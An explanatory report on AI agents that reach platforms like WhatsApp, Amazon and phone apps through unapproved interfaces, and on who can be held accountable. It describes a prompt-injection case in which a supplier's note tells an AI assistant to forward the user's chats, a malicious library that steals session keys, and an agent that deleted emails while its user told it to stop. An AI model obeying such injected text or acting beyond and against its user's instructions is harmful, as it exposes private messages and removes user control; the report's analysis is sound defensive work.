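# AI agents that use unofficial interfaces, and who can be held to account for them

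## Official and unofficial interfaces

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a person's instructions by taking actions in other systems. People use agents to answer messages, compare prices, book travel and buy things. For nearly all of these tasks, the agent has to work inside a platform, which is an online service that someone else runs, such as WhatsApp or Amazon. The user is the person who holds the account on the platform and sets the agent to work.

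Some platforms offer an official interface for software. Many agents instead connect to a person's messaging account as an additional device, or click through a website where the person has already logged in. The platform never approved these unofficial interfaces, and its terms often forbid them. When an agent using one sends a wrong message or places an unwanted order, outsiders may struggle to establish that an agent did it, let alone whose agent it was.

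### What an official interface brings with it

An application programming interface (API) is a fixed set of requests that a program can send to a service and the replies it can expect. To send a chat message, for example, a program submits a short line of structured text containing the message and the chat it is for, whereas a person would type in a box and press a button. The program then receives a confirmation or an error code. An interface is official when the platform documents it, permits its use and can switch it off for individual registered programs.

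The messaging app Telegram has a simple official interface for programs, which it calls "bots". *Bots*, Telegram's introduction for developers, explains that a developer registers a bot by messaging an account called @BotFather, which replies with a token. The token is a secret string that identifies that bot. The bot sends it with its requests, so Telegram can log each request under the bot's name.

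Unlike a person, the bot cannot start a conversation with someone who has never written to it, and in a group it sees by default only the messages that concern it. When a program needs to work inside a person's own account, platforms commonly use OAuth, a standard that Hardt (2012) set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. The account holder approves the program through the platform, and the program receives limited access, such as permission to read a calendar but not to delete anything from it.

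Official interfaces also have rate limits, which cap how many actions one program may take in a given time. Telegram's *Bots FAQ* lists limits of about one message a second in a single chat, 20 a minute in a group, and roughly 30 a second for bulk notifications unless the developer pays for more. A bot that keeps exceeding a limit starts to receive 429 errors instead of having its messages delivered.

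A bot's owner can also shut it off by cancelling its token with a command to @BotFather, which The IoT Learning Initiative's *Telegram Bot* lists as "/revoke". Platforms can act against a program too, and registration gives them someone to notify. Under Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement*, when a business breaks the rules, Meta emails the account's administrators a summary of the violation, a list of any restrictions and instructions for an appeal.

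Official interfaces don't prove which person is controlling a bot. Telegram's bot accounts need no phone number, and anyone who obtains a bot's token has full control of it. If a token leaked, Telegram would still log a stranger's actions under the correct bot account.

### Three routes the platform has not approved

An unofficial interface is any route for software that the platform has not approved, whether or not the user has consented. Three kinds matter most for agents:

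- With a linked device, the agent joins a messaging account as an extra client, much as a laptop would, with its own keys and the account's powers.
- With a logged-in browser or phone screen, the agent reads what is displayed and clicks or types where the person would.
- With a copied token or an undocumented endpoint, the agent presents the secret that the platform issued when the person logged in, or sends requests to an address that the platform built for its own apps.

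*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions ways that agents already reach material behind a login, including logged-in browsers, login cookies that users hand over, and browser plugins.

"Unofficial" means only that the interface lacks approval. Using one doesn't require breaking encryption or guessing a password. For example, an agent can connect through WhatsApp's ordinary feature for linking devices, or visit an online shop in a browser, as most people do.

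### The user's permission and the platform's permission

The user and the platform can each give or withhold permission for an agent, and they often disagree. A Telegram bot that its user has registered and runs within the rules has permission from both. An agent that someone links to a personal WhatsApp account has that person's permission but not WhatsApp's. A program can also have the platform's approval but do more than its user agreed to.

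A thief has permission from neither the user nor the platform. Notebookcheck's *WhatsApp* (August 2026) describes a fraud in which thieves trick victims into approving a stranger's device on their account. The German cybersecurity agency BSI had warned about it that January. The fraud uses the same linking feature that a willing user would use to attach an agent. This partly explains why platforms are reluctant to assume that the user has consented, since an unofficial interface usually has no step in which the user tells the platform that the agent is theirs and what it may do.

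Pattison and colleagues give the user's permission a great deal of weight. In their view, a person who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent exercises a right the person already has. Blocking the agent therefore needs a justification. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define the dispute more narrowly, as being about whether the user must search the listings or read the messages by hand, since nobody denies that the user may do these things. They would protect the user's choice of an agent only if the user can revoke it and the agent stays within the account's existing powers and meets verifiable standards of safety and record-keeping.

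Platforms have real reasons to object. Zhang and Xu list extra load on servers, weaker signals for detecting fraud and the exposure of other people's data. They also list reasons that have more to do with revenue, since an agent can skip advertising and ranked results. The same ban can serve both purposes, so outsiders can't easily tell why a platform imposed it.

The case for the user looks stronger in shopping than in messaging, because a shopping agent mostly handles its user's own orders, while an agent in an inbox reads messages from friends, colleagues and customers who haven't given anyone permission.

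### Four questions about accountability

Whichever way that argument goes, someone may later have to find out what happened. Accountability here depends on establishing who acted, on whose authority, what they did, and who can stop it or must answer for it. If nobody can establish one of these, there is an accountability gap.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an incomplete log can hide who was at fault. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee, and the next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. If the log records only that the agent queried a database, and not the query or the data returned, no one can work out how the information got into the email. The log might also omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft and that a person then approved the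 revised one, facts that would change who was at fault.

Showing who authorized an action requires separate evidence, because knowing which software acted does not reveal who instructed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical schemes for providing this evidence, such as verifiable identities for agents and explicit, logged permissions from users, but says it is too early to know whether they will work at scale. Part of the difficulty is that different parties hold the evidence, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out.

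In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that accountability requires a forum, meaning some person or body that can question the actor, judge the answer and require a correction. Even a perfect log is only evidence for that forum and cannot replace it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described how the system records or monitors its actions. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described how an affected person could contest it. These counts don't measure how often remedies exist, because Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail and developers may have remedies that they do not publish. The counts do suggest that developers have put more effort into recording and monitoring actions than into remedies, or at least have written more about it.

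### The same message by two routes

OpenClaw, an open-source toolkit for building agents, can connect to more than twenty messaging channels, some through official interfaces and others through unofficial ones. *OpenClaw for messaging* is a first-hand account by the research team of the advertising group WPP, which set up the toolkit on Telegram through an official interface and on WhatsApp through an unofficial one. A user might, for example, tell such an agent to ask a supplier to deliver on Tuesday instead of Thursday.

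On Telegram, WPP's team took about five minutes to get a token from @BotFather and gave it to OpenClaw. The agent could then write as a bot, but only to people who had written to the bot first. In the example, it could send the request only if the supplier had already done that.

On WhatsApp, the team scanned a QR code with a phone, as a person does to use WhatsApp on a computer, and it took no longer. According to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* documentation page, the connection runs through Baileys, a software library that imitates WhatsApp's web client, and a program under the user's control holds the linked session. The agent could then read every message in the inbox and write to anyone, and WPP found that recipients could not distinguish it from the owner of the number.

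WPP tested both connections from the outside. Neither company shared its logs, so the entries for the platforms in the table below are inferred from how the two connections work.

| Afterwards, who can tell what? | Telegram bot | Linked WhatsApp device |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Which registered bot sent the message, when, and to which chat | Which account and which of its devices sent the message. No registered program stands behind it, though WhatsApp may suspect an unofficial client |
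| The recipient | That a bot wrote, because the chat carries a "bot" label | That the message came from the user's number |
| The user | That the bot is theirs. The conversation belongs to the bot's account, so the user needs the agent's own records to see what it wrote | That the message sits in their own chat, among those they typed. The list of linked devices gives a device's name, platform and last activity, without the messages it sent |

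The Telegram route shows much more clearly who acted. On WhatsApp, the message appears to everyone else to have come from the user. The user could truthfully say that an agent sent it, but could also falsely blame an agent for something they typed themselves. Neither platform has a record of the instruction about Tuesday, so neither can show whether the user authorized the message. Telegram can identify the account that registered the bot, but can't determine whether its owner asked for this message or the agent misread an email.

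An official interface can reduce the privacy of what an agent writes. Telegram's server processes the text, although Telegram warns that it may remove a bot's older messages soon afterwards. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption keeps the text from the company, leaving copies with the user and the supplier. But WhatsApp's own channel for outside agents, which WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026) reported to be in limited testing, does not use end-to-end encryption for those chats.

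The routes differ most in who can stop the agent. A supplier can block a Telegram bot and still receive the user's own messages, but blocking the agent on WhatsApp means blocking the user's number. Telegram can disable a single bot, whereas the penalty WPP describes on WhatsApp is an account ban, which would also cut off the user's private conversations. The user can stop the agent more easily, by logging its device out from a phone, provided they recognise the device. Notebookcheck found that the device list doesn't show when a device was linked.

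An agent that uses an official interface doesn't always need a separate, labelled account. Telegram also lets business users connect a bot that answers through their personal account, and the owner explicitly sets what the bot may do. The supplier writing to that account might not notice the bot, but Telegram would still know which program it had admitted and what the owner had allowed it to do.

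### Why people use unofficial routes

Agents often use an unofficial interface because there is no official one for the job. WPP found both channels quick to connect, so ease of setup does not explain the choice. WhatsApp's long-standing official interface was built for businesses that write to customers, and it does not give a program access to a personal inbox. The new agent channel does not either, because an agent there sees only what the user sends it. WPP notes that OpenClaw relies on undocumented Apple interfaces for iMessage.

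In other cases an official interface exists, but its rules forbid the intended use. Telegram's ban on unsolicited messages from bots is a mild and defensible example, since it keeps out a good deal of spam. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, went much further on 15 October 2025, when it announced a policy barring other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* quotes the resulting terms of January 2026, under which AI providers are "strictly prohibited" from using the interface to offer such assistants.

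An access fee can have the same effect as a ban. Meta readmitted the assistants to WhatsApp for a fee on 4 March 2026, but the European Commission preliminarily concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the earlier exclusion. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms until the antitrust investigation ends (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

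That order helps companies that offer chat assistants on WhatsApp. It doesn't help users who want an agent to read and answer their personal messages, and for them the linked device remains the obvious option. It is unknown how many people moved to unofficial routes because Meta closed the official one or charged for it. But the incentive is clear, because the unapproved route on WhatsApp has no access fee, takes a few minutes to set up and lets the agent do more than any approved route.

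## Agents linked to a messaging account as an extra device

Until 2021, WhatsApp on an extra device such as a laptop only mirrored the phone, so it stopped working when the phone's battery died. Meta (2021) then announced a redesign in which up to four other devices connect to WhatsApp independently, each with its own encryption keys. An agent on a home computer or a rented server can therefore keep reading and sending messages while its user's phone is off.

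### How WhatsApp links a device

For WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, each device has a public key, which it shares, and a private key, which it keeps. It uses the private key to read messages meant for it and to sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. WhatsApp (2016), in a white paper last revised in August 2024, gives the steps for linking a device by QR code:

1. The new device displays a QR code containing its public key and a one-time secret. The phone's camera picks up the secret, which never passes through WhatsApp's server.
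2. The phone signs the new device's public key with its own private key. It also signs an updated list of the account's devices.
3. The phone sends all this to WhatsApp's server, along with a check value computed from the one-time secret. The server stores the device list and forwards the signed key and the check value to the new device.
4. The new device uses the secret to confirm that the answer came from the phone that scanned the code. It then signs the phone's public key in return and uploads its own public keys, so that other people's apps can encrypt messages for it.

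Instead of scanning a QR code, a user can type an eight-character code into the phone, which leads to the same exchange of signatures. Immediately after the devices are linked, the phone encrypts a copy of recent chats and sends it to the new device. An agent therefore receives conversations from before it was connected.

From then on, when someone writes to the user, the sender's app requests the keys of every device on the user's account from the server, checks the signatures, and encrypts a separate copy of the message for each device. If the supplier from the earlier example writes to a user who has a phone, a laptop and an agent, the supplier's phone encrypts three copies, one of them for the agent. The agent also receives messages that the user sends from the phone, because an app encrypts a copy for each of the sender's other devices. If an app has an outdated device list and leaves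 out a new device, the server alerts the app, which then sends the missing copy. In a group, each member's app shares an encryption key with every member's devices, and the server passes on a single encrypted message.

The signatures prove that the phone approved a key but don't show what software holds it. A program that creates a valid key, displays a QR code and follows the protocol will appear in the device list and receive whatever WhatsApp's own desktop app would. WhatsApp can't distinguish the program from its own app through the key exchange, though it may still recognise the program by its behaviour and ban the account.

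When the user logs a device out, the phone signs a new list without it. WhatsApp's server can also log a device out, and does so automatically when the main phone has been inactive for a long time. If someone has stolen a linked device's keys, the user can delete and reinstall WhatsApp on the phone, which gives the phone a new key and revokes every linked device at once. None of these steps deletes messages that an agent has already saved or sent elsewhere.

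### From a WhatsApp relay to OpenClaw

OpenClaw began as a small tool for passing WhatsApp messages to and from a program. The programmer Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced its names through the project's version history. On 24 November 2025 it was "Warelay — WhatsApp Relay CLI (Twilio)". Twilio is a company that gives businesses access to WhatsApp's official interface. By the next day, the project was described as "Twilio-backed or QR-linked". It went through several more names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By mid-February, 196,000 people had starred it on GitHub, which hosts its code.

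Clawdbot's developers removed support for the official route, Twilio, and explained why in *WhatsApp (web provider)*, a documentation page from January 2026. Meta doesn't let a business number start a new exchange once 24 hours have passed without a reply, which is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to send reminders. WhatsApp also blocked the number when it sent frequent messages. The developers did not give Meta's ban on general-purpose assistants as a reason.

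Other agent makers have kept the official route. Hermes, from Nous Research, can use either Meta's official business interface or a linked device. According to Nous Research's *WhatsApp Business Cloud API Setup*, the official option requires a Meta business account, a separate phone number and a public web address, and after 24 hours the agent can reply only with a template that Meta has approved. With this option, the user does not risk a ban. An assistant can evidently work under these conditions if its user mainly wants to talk to it rather than have it read their personal chats.

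### One message, from the sender to the reply

Baileys, the library that connects OpenClaw to WhatsApp, is a reverse-engineered web client. Its maintainers have no affiliation with Meta and discourage bulk or automated messaging, according to *Debugging OpenClaw on WhatsApp*, a guide by Operator, a company that hosts OpenClaw for customers. When WhatsApp changes its protocol, the connection can fail for every user at once until the maintainers update the library.

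Suppose the supplier writes that Tuesday no longer works. The supplier's phone encrypts a copy for the agent's linked device. Baileys decrypts it and passes the text to the gateway, OpenClaw's program on the user's machine. The gateway checks whether this sender is allowed to trigger the agent. If so, it adds context, such as the earlier message the supplier was quoting, and sends everything to the language model. Unless the user runs a model on their own hardware, the readable text goes to a model vendor.

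The supplier meanwhile sees familiar signs of a person at the other end. By default, OpenClaw sends a read receipt for each message it accepts, and it can show the "typing" indicator while the model works. A read receipt normally suggests that someone has opened the chat, but here it shows only that the gateway accepted the message, which the user may not have seen.

After the model produces an answer, the gateway splits it into pieces of up to 4,000 characters, which Baileys encrypts and sends from the user's number. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of what the agent wrote. The transcript can include replies that never arrived, because OpenClaw checks delivery separately and counts a reply as sent only after Baileys returns a message ID. In a dispute with the supplier, the transcript alone would not prove that the supplier received anything.

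### Who can set the agent off

The user decides who can trigger the agent, using settings on their own machine. For private chats, OpenClaw's default is "pairing". An unknown sender receives a code, and the agent ignores their messages until the user approves the code. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* gives three alternatives, in which the agent answers only the numbers on a list, anyone, or no one. When someone connects their personal number, the setup program starts with a list that includes that number. The user then gives the agent orders by messaging themselves, and messages from friends don't trigger it.

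Groups have separate rules. By default, only approved senders can trigger the agent, and they have to mention it. In January 2026, the default let any group member trigger it.

These lists restrict who can give the agent work, but do much less to restrict whom it can message. OpenClaw's *Security* states that an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and messaging services unless the user sets further limits. An agent that takes instructions only from its user can therefore still message the wrong person.

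OpenClaw also adds a prefix to the agent's replies when users message their own number, because both sides of that conversation appear under the same name. The January documentation used "[clawdbot]" as its example. The automatic prefix is a safeguard for this private chat. Users can configure a prefix for replies more generally, but WhatsApp's protocol doesn't require one.

WhatsApp's server manages devices and deliveries but can't read message text, so it sees very little of these arrangements:

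| Control | Who sets it | What WhatsApp can see | What the other person is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking and logging out the device | The user, on the phone | That the account has another device | No notice that it is an agent |
| Approval of private senders | The user, in OpenClaw | None of the settings | An unknown sender may get a pairing code. Someone left off a fixed list hears nothing |
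| Group rules | The user, in OpenClaw | None of the settings | Nothing, unless the agent replies |
| Label on replies | The user, in OpenClaw | Nothing, since the label is part of the encrypted text | That an agent wrote, if the user has chosen a prefix that makes this clear |
| Read receipts | The user, in OpenClaw | An ordinary receipt from a linked device | That the message was read |

OpenClaw filters messages only after they arrive. If the user excludes a group, the linked device still receives and decrypts the group's messages, and the user relies on OpenClaw to discard them before they reach the agent. Telegram's server, by contrast, does not send bots most group messages.

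### The other people in the chat

Nobody asks the user's contacts whether an agent may read their messages. Their phones encrypt copies of these messages for the agent without notifying them.

WhatsApp's security codes could give an attentive contact a clue that someone has linked an agent. Each chat has a code computed from the keys of everyone's devices, which people can compare to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, contacts may need to refresh the code after someone adds or removes a device. But Meta designed the system so that people don't have to compare codes again whenever a friend links a new device, such as a laptop, so they have no particular reason to look when a friend links an agent. Each message between two accounts also includes a flag showing the receiving app whether the sender has any linked devices, but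 this flag is the same for a laptop as for an agent.

When a business links Meta's official interface, the Cloud API, to its WhatsApp Business app, customers see a system message saying that the chat is no longer end-to-end encrypted, because Meta now processes the messages for the business. A Cloud API linked in this way also receives no group messages. WhatsApp also stops considering a chat end-to-end encrypted, and tells the customer, when a business hires an outside company to run its connection. A person who writes to a friend with a linked agent can be in much the same position, since the friend's software may pass the text to a model vendor. WhatsApp doesn't warn them, because it has registered the agent as an ordinary device.

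A user who links an agent to a messaging account as an extra device no longer chooses which messages to share with it. The linked device receives all of them, including recent messages that people sent before the agent was linked. Defenders of agents can fairly reply that recipients have always been free to share messages, and Zhang and Xu point out that the user is entitled to read them. People already forward messages, take screenshots and paste conversations into chatbots, usually without asking, but they decide which ones to share.

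Group chats make this harder to defend. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, WhatsApp has no separate bot user, so the agent can see any group that its user belongs to. Where a group requires a mention, the gateway stores up to 50 messages by default that don't mention the agent, and gives them to the model as background when someone mentions it. The approval list determines who can trigger the agent, but it doesn't filter this background by default. A group member who isn't on the list can't give the agent orders, but their messages can still go to the model vendor. Only the user can filter out unapproved senders or turn off the stored history, and the other member may not know that the history is stored.

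Elsewhere, OpenClaw's documentation describes a private group of trusted family or friends as a normal place to let every member trigger the agent. The user may have good reason to trust the other members with the agent, but that doesn't mean they are happy to have it there.

Giving the agent its own phone number avoids much of the problem. The agent then sees only the chats that involve that number, and contacts can decide whether to write to it, though the user still has to tell people that the number belongs to an agent. The January documentation recommended a separate number, and the current version still calls the personal number a "fallback". If a user insists on connecting a personal account, a label on every reply would at least identify what the agent writes. The label would not help people whose messages the agent only reads, so the user would have to tell them directly.

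### Incoming messages as instructions

Once an agent reads messages, anyone who can get text in front of it may be able to influence what it does. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, hoping the model will follow them. For example, a delivery note from a supplier might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the user's recent chats to another number.

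Approving senders helps because it keeps strangers' private messages from reaching the model. But OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that an attack is possible even when only the user can message the agent, because web pages, emails and attachments can carry instructions. If the user forwards the delivery note and asks for a summary, the hostile text reaches the model in a message from an approved sender.

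Willison's rule, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), is that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. Connecting a personal messaging account can meet all three conditions at once, because the account holds private conversations, receives messages from outsiders and can send messages to anyone.

An injected instruction might also outlast the conversation it arrived in. Palo Alto Networks objected in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that OpenClaw stored web content, user commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, without marking which were trustworthy. This is a criticism of the design, not a report of an attack, and the company sells security products. Still, if an agent can't tell where a remembered instruction came from, its user will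 have trouble finding out afterwards.

OpenClaw's developers recommend using a strong model, since smaller and older ones are easier to manipulate, and enforcing limits outside the model. A user can restrict the agent's tools, require approval before it runs a command, or confine group conversations to an isolated container. Approval requests can appear in WhatsApp, where the user answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the user has to set them up first. One suggested configuration isolates groups but leaves the agent with full tools in private chats. That makes sense if strangers are the main worry, but it wouldn't contain an attack hidden in a document that the user forwards.

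An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and carried on while she messaged it to stop. According to her account, which Willison reproduces, she had to run to her computer to stop it. Logging out a linked device would not have solved this either, because that cuts the agent off from WhatsApp but leaves the program running with access to everything else, including email.

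### Installations open to the internet

The gateway holds the keys to the linked device and often to many other accounts, so whoever controls the gateway controls them too. On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw's web page for managing the gateway is reachable only from that computer, but some users have exposed it to the internet. Krebs on Security reported in March 2026 that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, had described on social media how a quick search turned up hundreds of these exposed servers.

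On a misconfigured server, O'Reilly said, an outsider could read every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages and attachments from all the connected services. The outsider could also write to the user's contacts as the user, and alter or hide messages before the agent's interface displayed them. Even an honest user would then find it hard to say what the agent had done. O'Reilly's figure counts exposed servers and doesn't show how many were broken into.

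OpenClaw's developers now describe its defaults as conservative, except that the ready-made container images, which people often use to run software on servers, accept outside connections by default. The developers tell users to add authentication. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per gateway and isn't built to protect people who share a gateway from one another. A small company that connects several employees' accounts to one installation would therefore be relying on a protection that the developers don't offer.

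### Tampered copies of the library

A user who approves every sender and keeps the gateway off the internet can still lose the account through the library that connects to WhatsApp. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December on "lotusbail", a malicious package on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download code. Someone using the name "seiren_primrose" had uploaded it in May. When the article appeared, the package had more than 56,000 downloads, 711 of them in the previous week, and was still available on npm.

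Koi Security, which analysed the package, found that it was a modified copy of Baileys. It sent and received messages normally, as a programmer testing it would expect, but it also copied the login tokens and session keys, every message sent or received, the contact list with phone numbers, and media files. It encrypted the copies before sending them to the attacker's server so that anyone monitoring the network couldn't read them. It also contained 27 traps that froze the program if someone tried to inspect it with debugging tools.

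WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the messages, because the library decrypted them. The same would be true of any tampered client, and this is one of the risks a user accepts when they replace WhatsApp's own software with someone else's.

When a programmer connected an account, the package also linked the attacker's device by hijacking the eight-character pairing process with a code the attacker had built in. The attacker could then read and send messages. Deleting the package didn't remove the device, which stayed linked until the user logged it out on the phone. Notebookcheck notes that WhatsApp tells users to log out any device they don't recognise. That advice is harder to follow for someone who has deliberately linked an agent, since they already expect to see an entry that isn't their phone or laptop.

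The download count doesn't measure how many people the attacker spied on. Programmers and automated systems may download the same package many times, and some people who download a library never connect an account to it. But a single installation could expose everyone who wrote to the connected account. OpenClaw uses the original Baileys package, which has a different name on npm, so a normal OpenClaw installation would not have included lotusbail.

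The stolen keys may make it harder to work out who sent a message than the extra device does. The attacker's own device is a separate entry on the account, so WhatsApp's server can distinguish messages sent from it. If the attacker used the keys copied from the user's agent, the message would appear to come from the device the user had approved.

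## Agents that operate a logged-in browser or phone screen

An agent that clicks through a shop's website in a browser where its user is already logged in uses that person's login, as does an agent that taps through the apps on someone's phone. These agents therefore have no entry of their own on the account, whereas an agent linked to WhatsApp appears in the account's list of devices.

### How Comet carries out a task

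Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can act on web pages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, described its design in a brief supporting Perplexity in the lawsuit that Amazon brought over Comet. An ordinary browser and the assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI systems that direct the assistant run on Perplexity's servers. The law firm Ropes & Gray summarised the appeals court's description of the same design. Together, the two accounts give this sequence for a user who asks the assistant to find printer ink on Amazon:

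1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request. It may also send browsing history that could be relevant.
3. Perplexity's AI systems choose the next step and send back an instruction, such as to open a particular product.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends Amazon the request that a click by the user would have sent. The cycle then repeats with the new page.

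Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the user's password stays on the user's computer. When someone logs in to Amazon, its server generates a cookie, a string of characters unique to that user. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back on later visits to keep the user logged in, as most browsers do, so the assistant doesn't need the password.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation says in its brief that Perplexity's servers receive only "limited information" about the page. That may be fair for a public product page, but a screenshot of an order history would contain much more. The Foundation acknowledges that the assistant can see a user's past purchases if the user tells it to open a page that displays them. Perplexity can therefore receive private account information without holding the login.

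### What the shop's server receives

When the assistant opens a product page, Amazon's server receives roughly four things:

- the request itself, which names the page to open or the action to take
- the login cookie, which identifies the customer's account
- the internet address of the customer's connection, which the server needs in order to reply
- the user-agent string, a short text by which a browser or program tells a website what it is

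The first three are the same whether the customer or the assistant clicked. Amazon doesn't receive the customer's original request, the screenshots or Perplexity's instructions, because these are sent only between the customer's computer and Perplexity.

The user-agent string is the obvious place for an agent to identify itself. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity then declined to send a string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as unusual click patterns, to distinguish the assistant from an ordinary customer.

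Even a distinctive string would show only that a visitor claimed to be Comet's assistant, since any program can send whatever text its developer chooses. A missing string is even weaker evidence, because people and undeclared agents both lack one.

Suppose the assistant orders ink for the wrong printer and the customer demands a refund. Amazon can show which account placed the order and when, but not whether the customer or the assistant chose the ink. If there is a record of what the customer asked for, it would be on the customer's computer or with Perplexity.

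### When the browser runs in a data centre

Other agents use a browser on a remote server. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a security study from Ben-Gurion University, distinguishes agents by where the browser runs and what it inherits from the user. The study tested Do Browser, Browser Use, OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator, which is unrelated to the company called Operator that hosts OpenClaw. It did not test Comet, which resembles Do Browser in working inside the user's everyday browser. The last two rows of the table are inferences from where each browser runs.

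| | The user's everyday browser (Do Browser, Comet) | A fresh browser on the user's computer (Browser Use) | A browser in a data centre (OpenOperator, OpenAI's Operator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins the agent can use | Every site where the user is already logged in | None at first, then any site the user or agent logs in to during the task | None at first. OpenAI's Operator lets the user log in and can keep the login for later sessions |
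| Files on the user's computer | Depends on the permissions the user has granted | Available by default | Out of reach |
| Internet address the site receives | The user's | The user's | Normally the data centre's |
| Who can record each click | The user's computer, and the agent maker for whatever the agent sends it | The same | The agent maker, or the company that hosts the browser |

If a visitor's IP address belongs to a data centre, a shop has reason to suspect that the visitor is software, because few people shop from such addresses. But the address identifies only the company that runs the servers, so the shop still has to rely on the account to identify the customer.

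When the agent maker keeps the login, the cookie sits on the maker's servers or those of its hosting company. A break-in there could expose the accounts of many more customers than a break-in at one customer's computer. But the remote browser keeps a misdirected agent away from the customer's files and the other sites where they are logged in.

The remote browser can also produce a better record than the user's own computer, because its operator controls the whole session and can log every page, click and reply in one place. An ordinary browsing history on the user's computer lists the pages visited but not whether the user or the agent chose to open them. But with a remote browser, the agent maker holds the main evidence about its own product's mistakes, and a customer or shop would have to ask for it.

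### Phone assistants and the Doubao dispute

Phones normally prevent one app from reading another's screen, so a phone agent needs special permission. It can get this through the accessibility features designed for disabled users, or the phone's manufacturer can build deeper access into the system.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took the second route with its Doubao phone assistant. The assistant depends on phone makers to authorise its access (Caixin Global, *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant*, 2025). ByteDance's first partner was the Chinese manufacturer ZTE, whose Nubia M153 went on sale in small quantities on 1 December 2025.

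The assistant reads the screen and simulates taps, so it can try to use an app even if the developer hasn't added support for it. If the user asks for a milk tea, for example, it can open a delivery app, find a shop and fill in the order, leaving the user to confirm the payment. Because it has system-level access, it can do this in the background, whereas an ordinary accessibility tool has to take over the visible screen.

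Within days, apps began blocking ByteDance's assistant. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reported on 4 December that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had logged users out after the assistant tried to operate it. Users saw a message about an abnormal "login environment". Two banks' apps displayed warnings asking users to switch the assistant off. Apps have an advantage over websites in detecting such an assistant, because their code runs on the phone and may be able to inspect the device.

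Tencent denied targeting the phone, and a WeChat representative said the assistant might have set off existing security controls. That is plausible, and Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) also attributes the logouts to the way the assistant imitated human taps. But Tencent competes with ByteDance in AI assistants, and outsiders can't see how Tencent set its controls. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function on 3 December, and two days later it restricted the assistant in financial apps, games and apps that reward users for activity.

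In September 2026, ByteDance launched a consumer version and sought developers' permission through its Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). A developer can refuse the assistant or restrict it to certain pages and actions. Developers can also separately forbid screenshots, simulated typing or changes to content (罗, 2026, *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*).

For the first 30 days, the assistant operated other companies' apps only if their developers had agreed. When the new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September, reporters from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 tried to have the assistant post, shop and order food through WeChat, Taobao, Meituan and other apps. They reported in *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) that it could operate none of them, though it could use ByteDance's own products.

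From 24 September, owners of the new phone were logged out of Honor of Kings, a Tencent game, and some received short bans for using "third-party assistive tools". ByteDance said that its assistant had not interacted with the game. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported in *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) that journalists later triggered the game's security controls even with screen automation switched off. If so, something about the phone itself triggered the controls, and people could lose access to the game without letting an agent play it. Yicai Global reported in *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) that the cause was unconfirmed in mid-October.

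The 30 days ended on 14 October 2026, and ByteDance published a list of the apps that had refused. It grew during the day to 155. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) broke down the total:

| Company and its affiliates | Apps refusing |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 |
| Alibaba | 23 |
| Kuaishou (short video) | 14 |
| Meituan (food delivery and local services) | 11 |
| Ezviz (home security cameras) | 7 |
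| Others, including several banks and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi | 34 |

People can still use these apps on the phone by hand. The list gives no reasons for the refusals. In *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, 吕 (2026) suggests several reasons, depending on the type of app, including the privacy of messages, mistaken payments, banks' identity checks and cheating in games. Refusals by rival AI apps look more like a response to competition, since the assistant could use those apps while keeping the customer.

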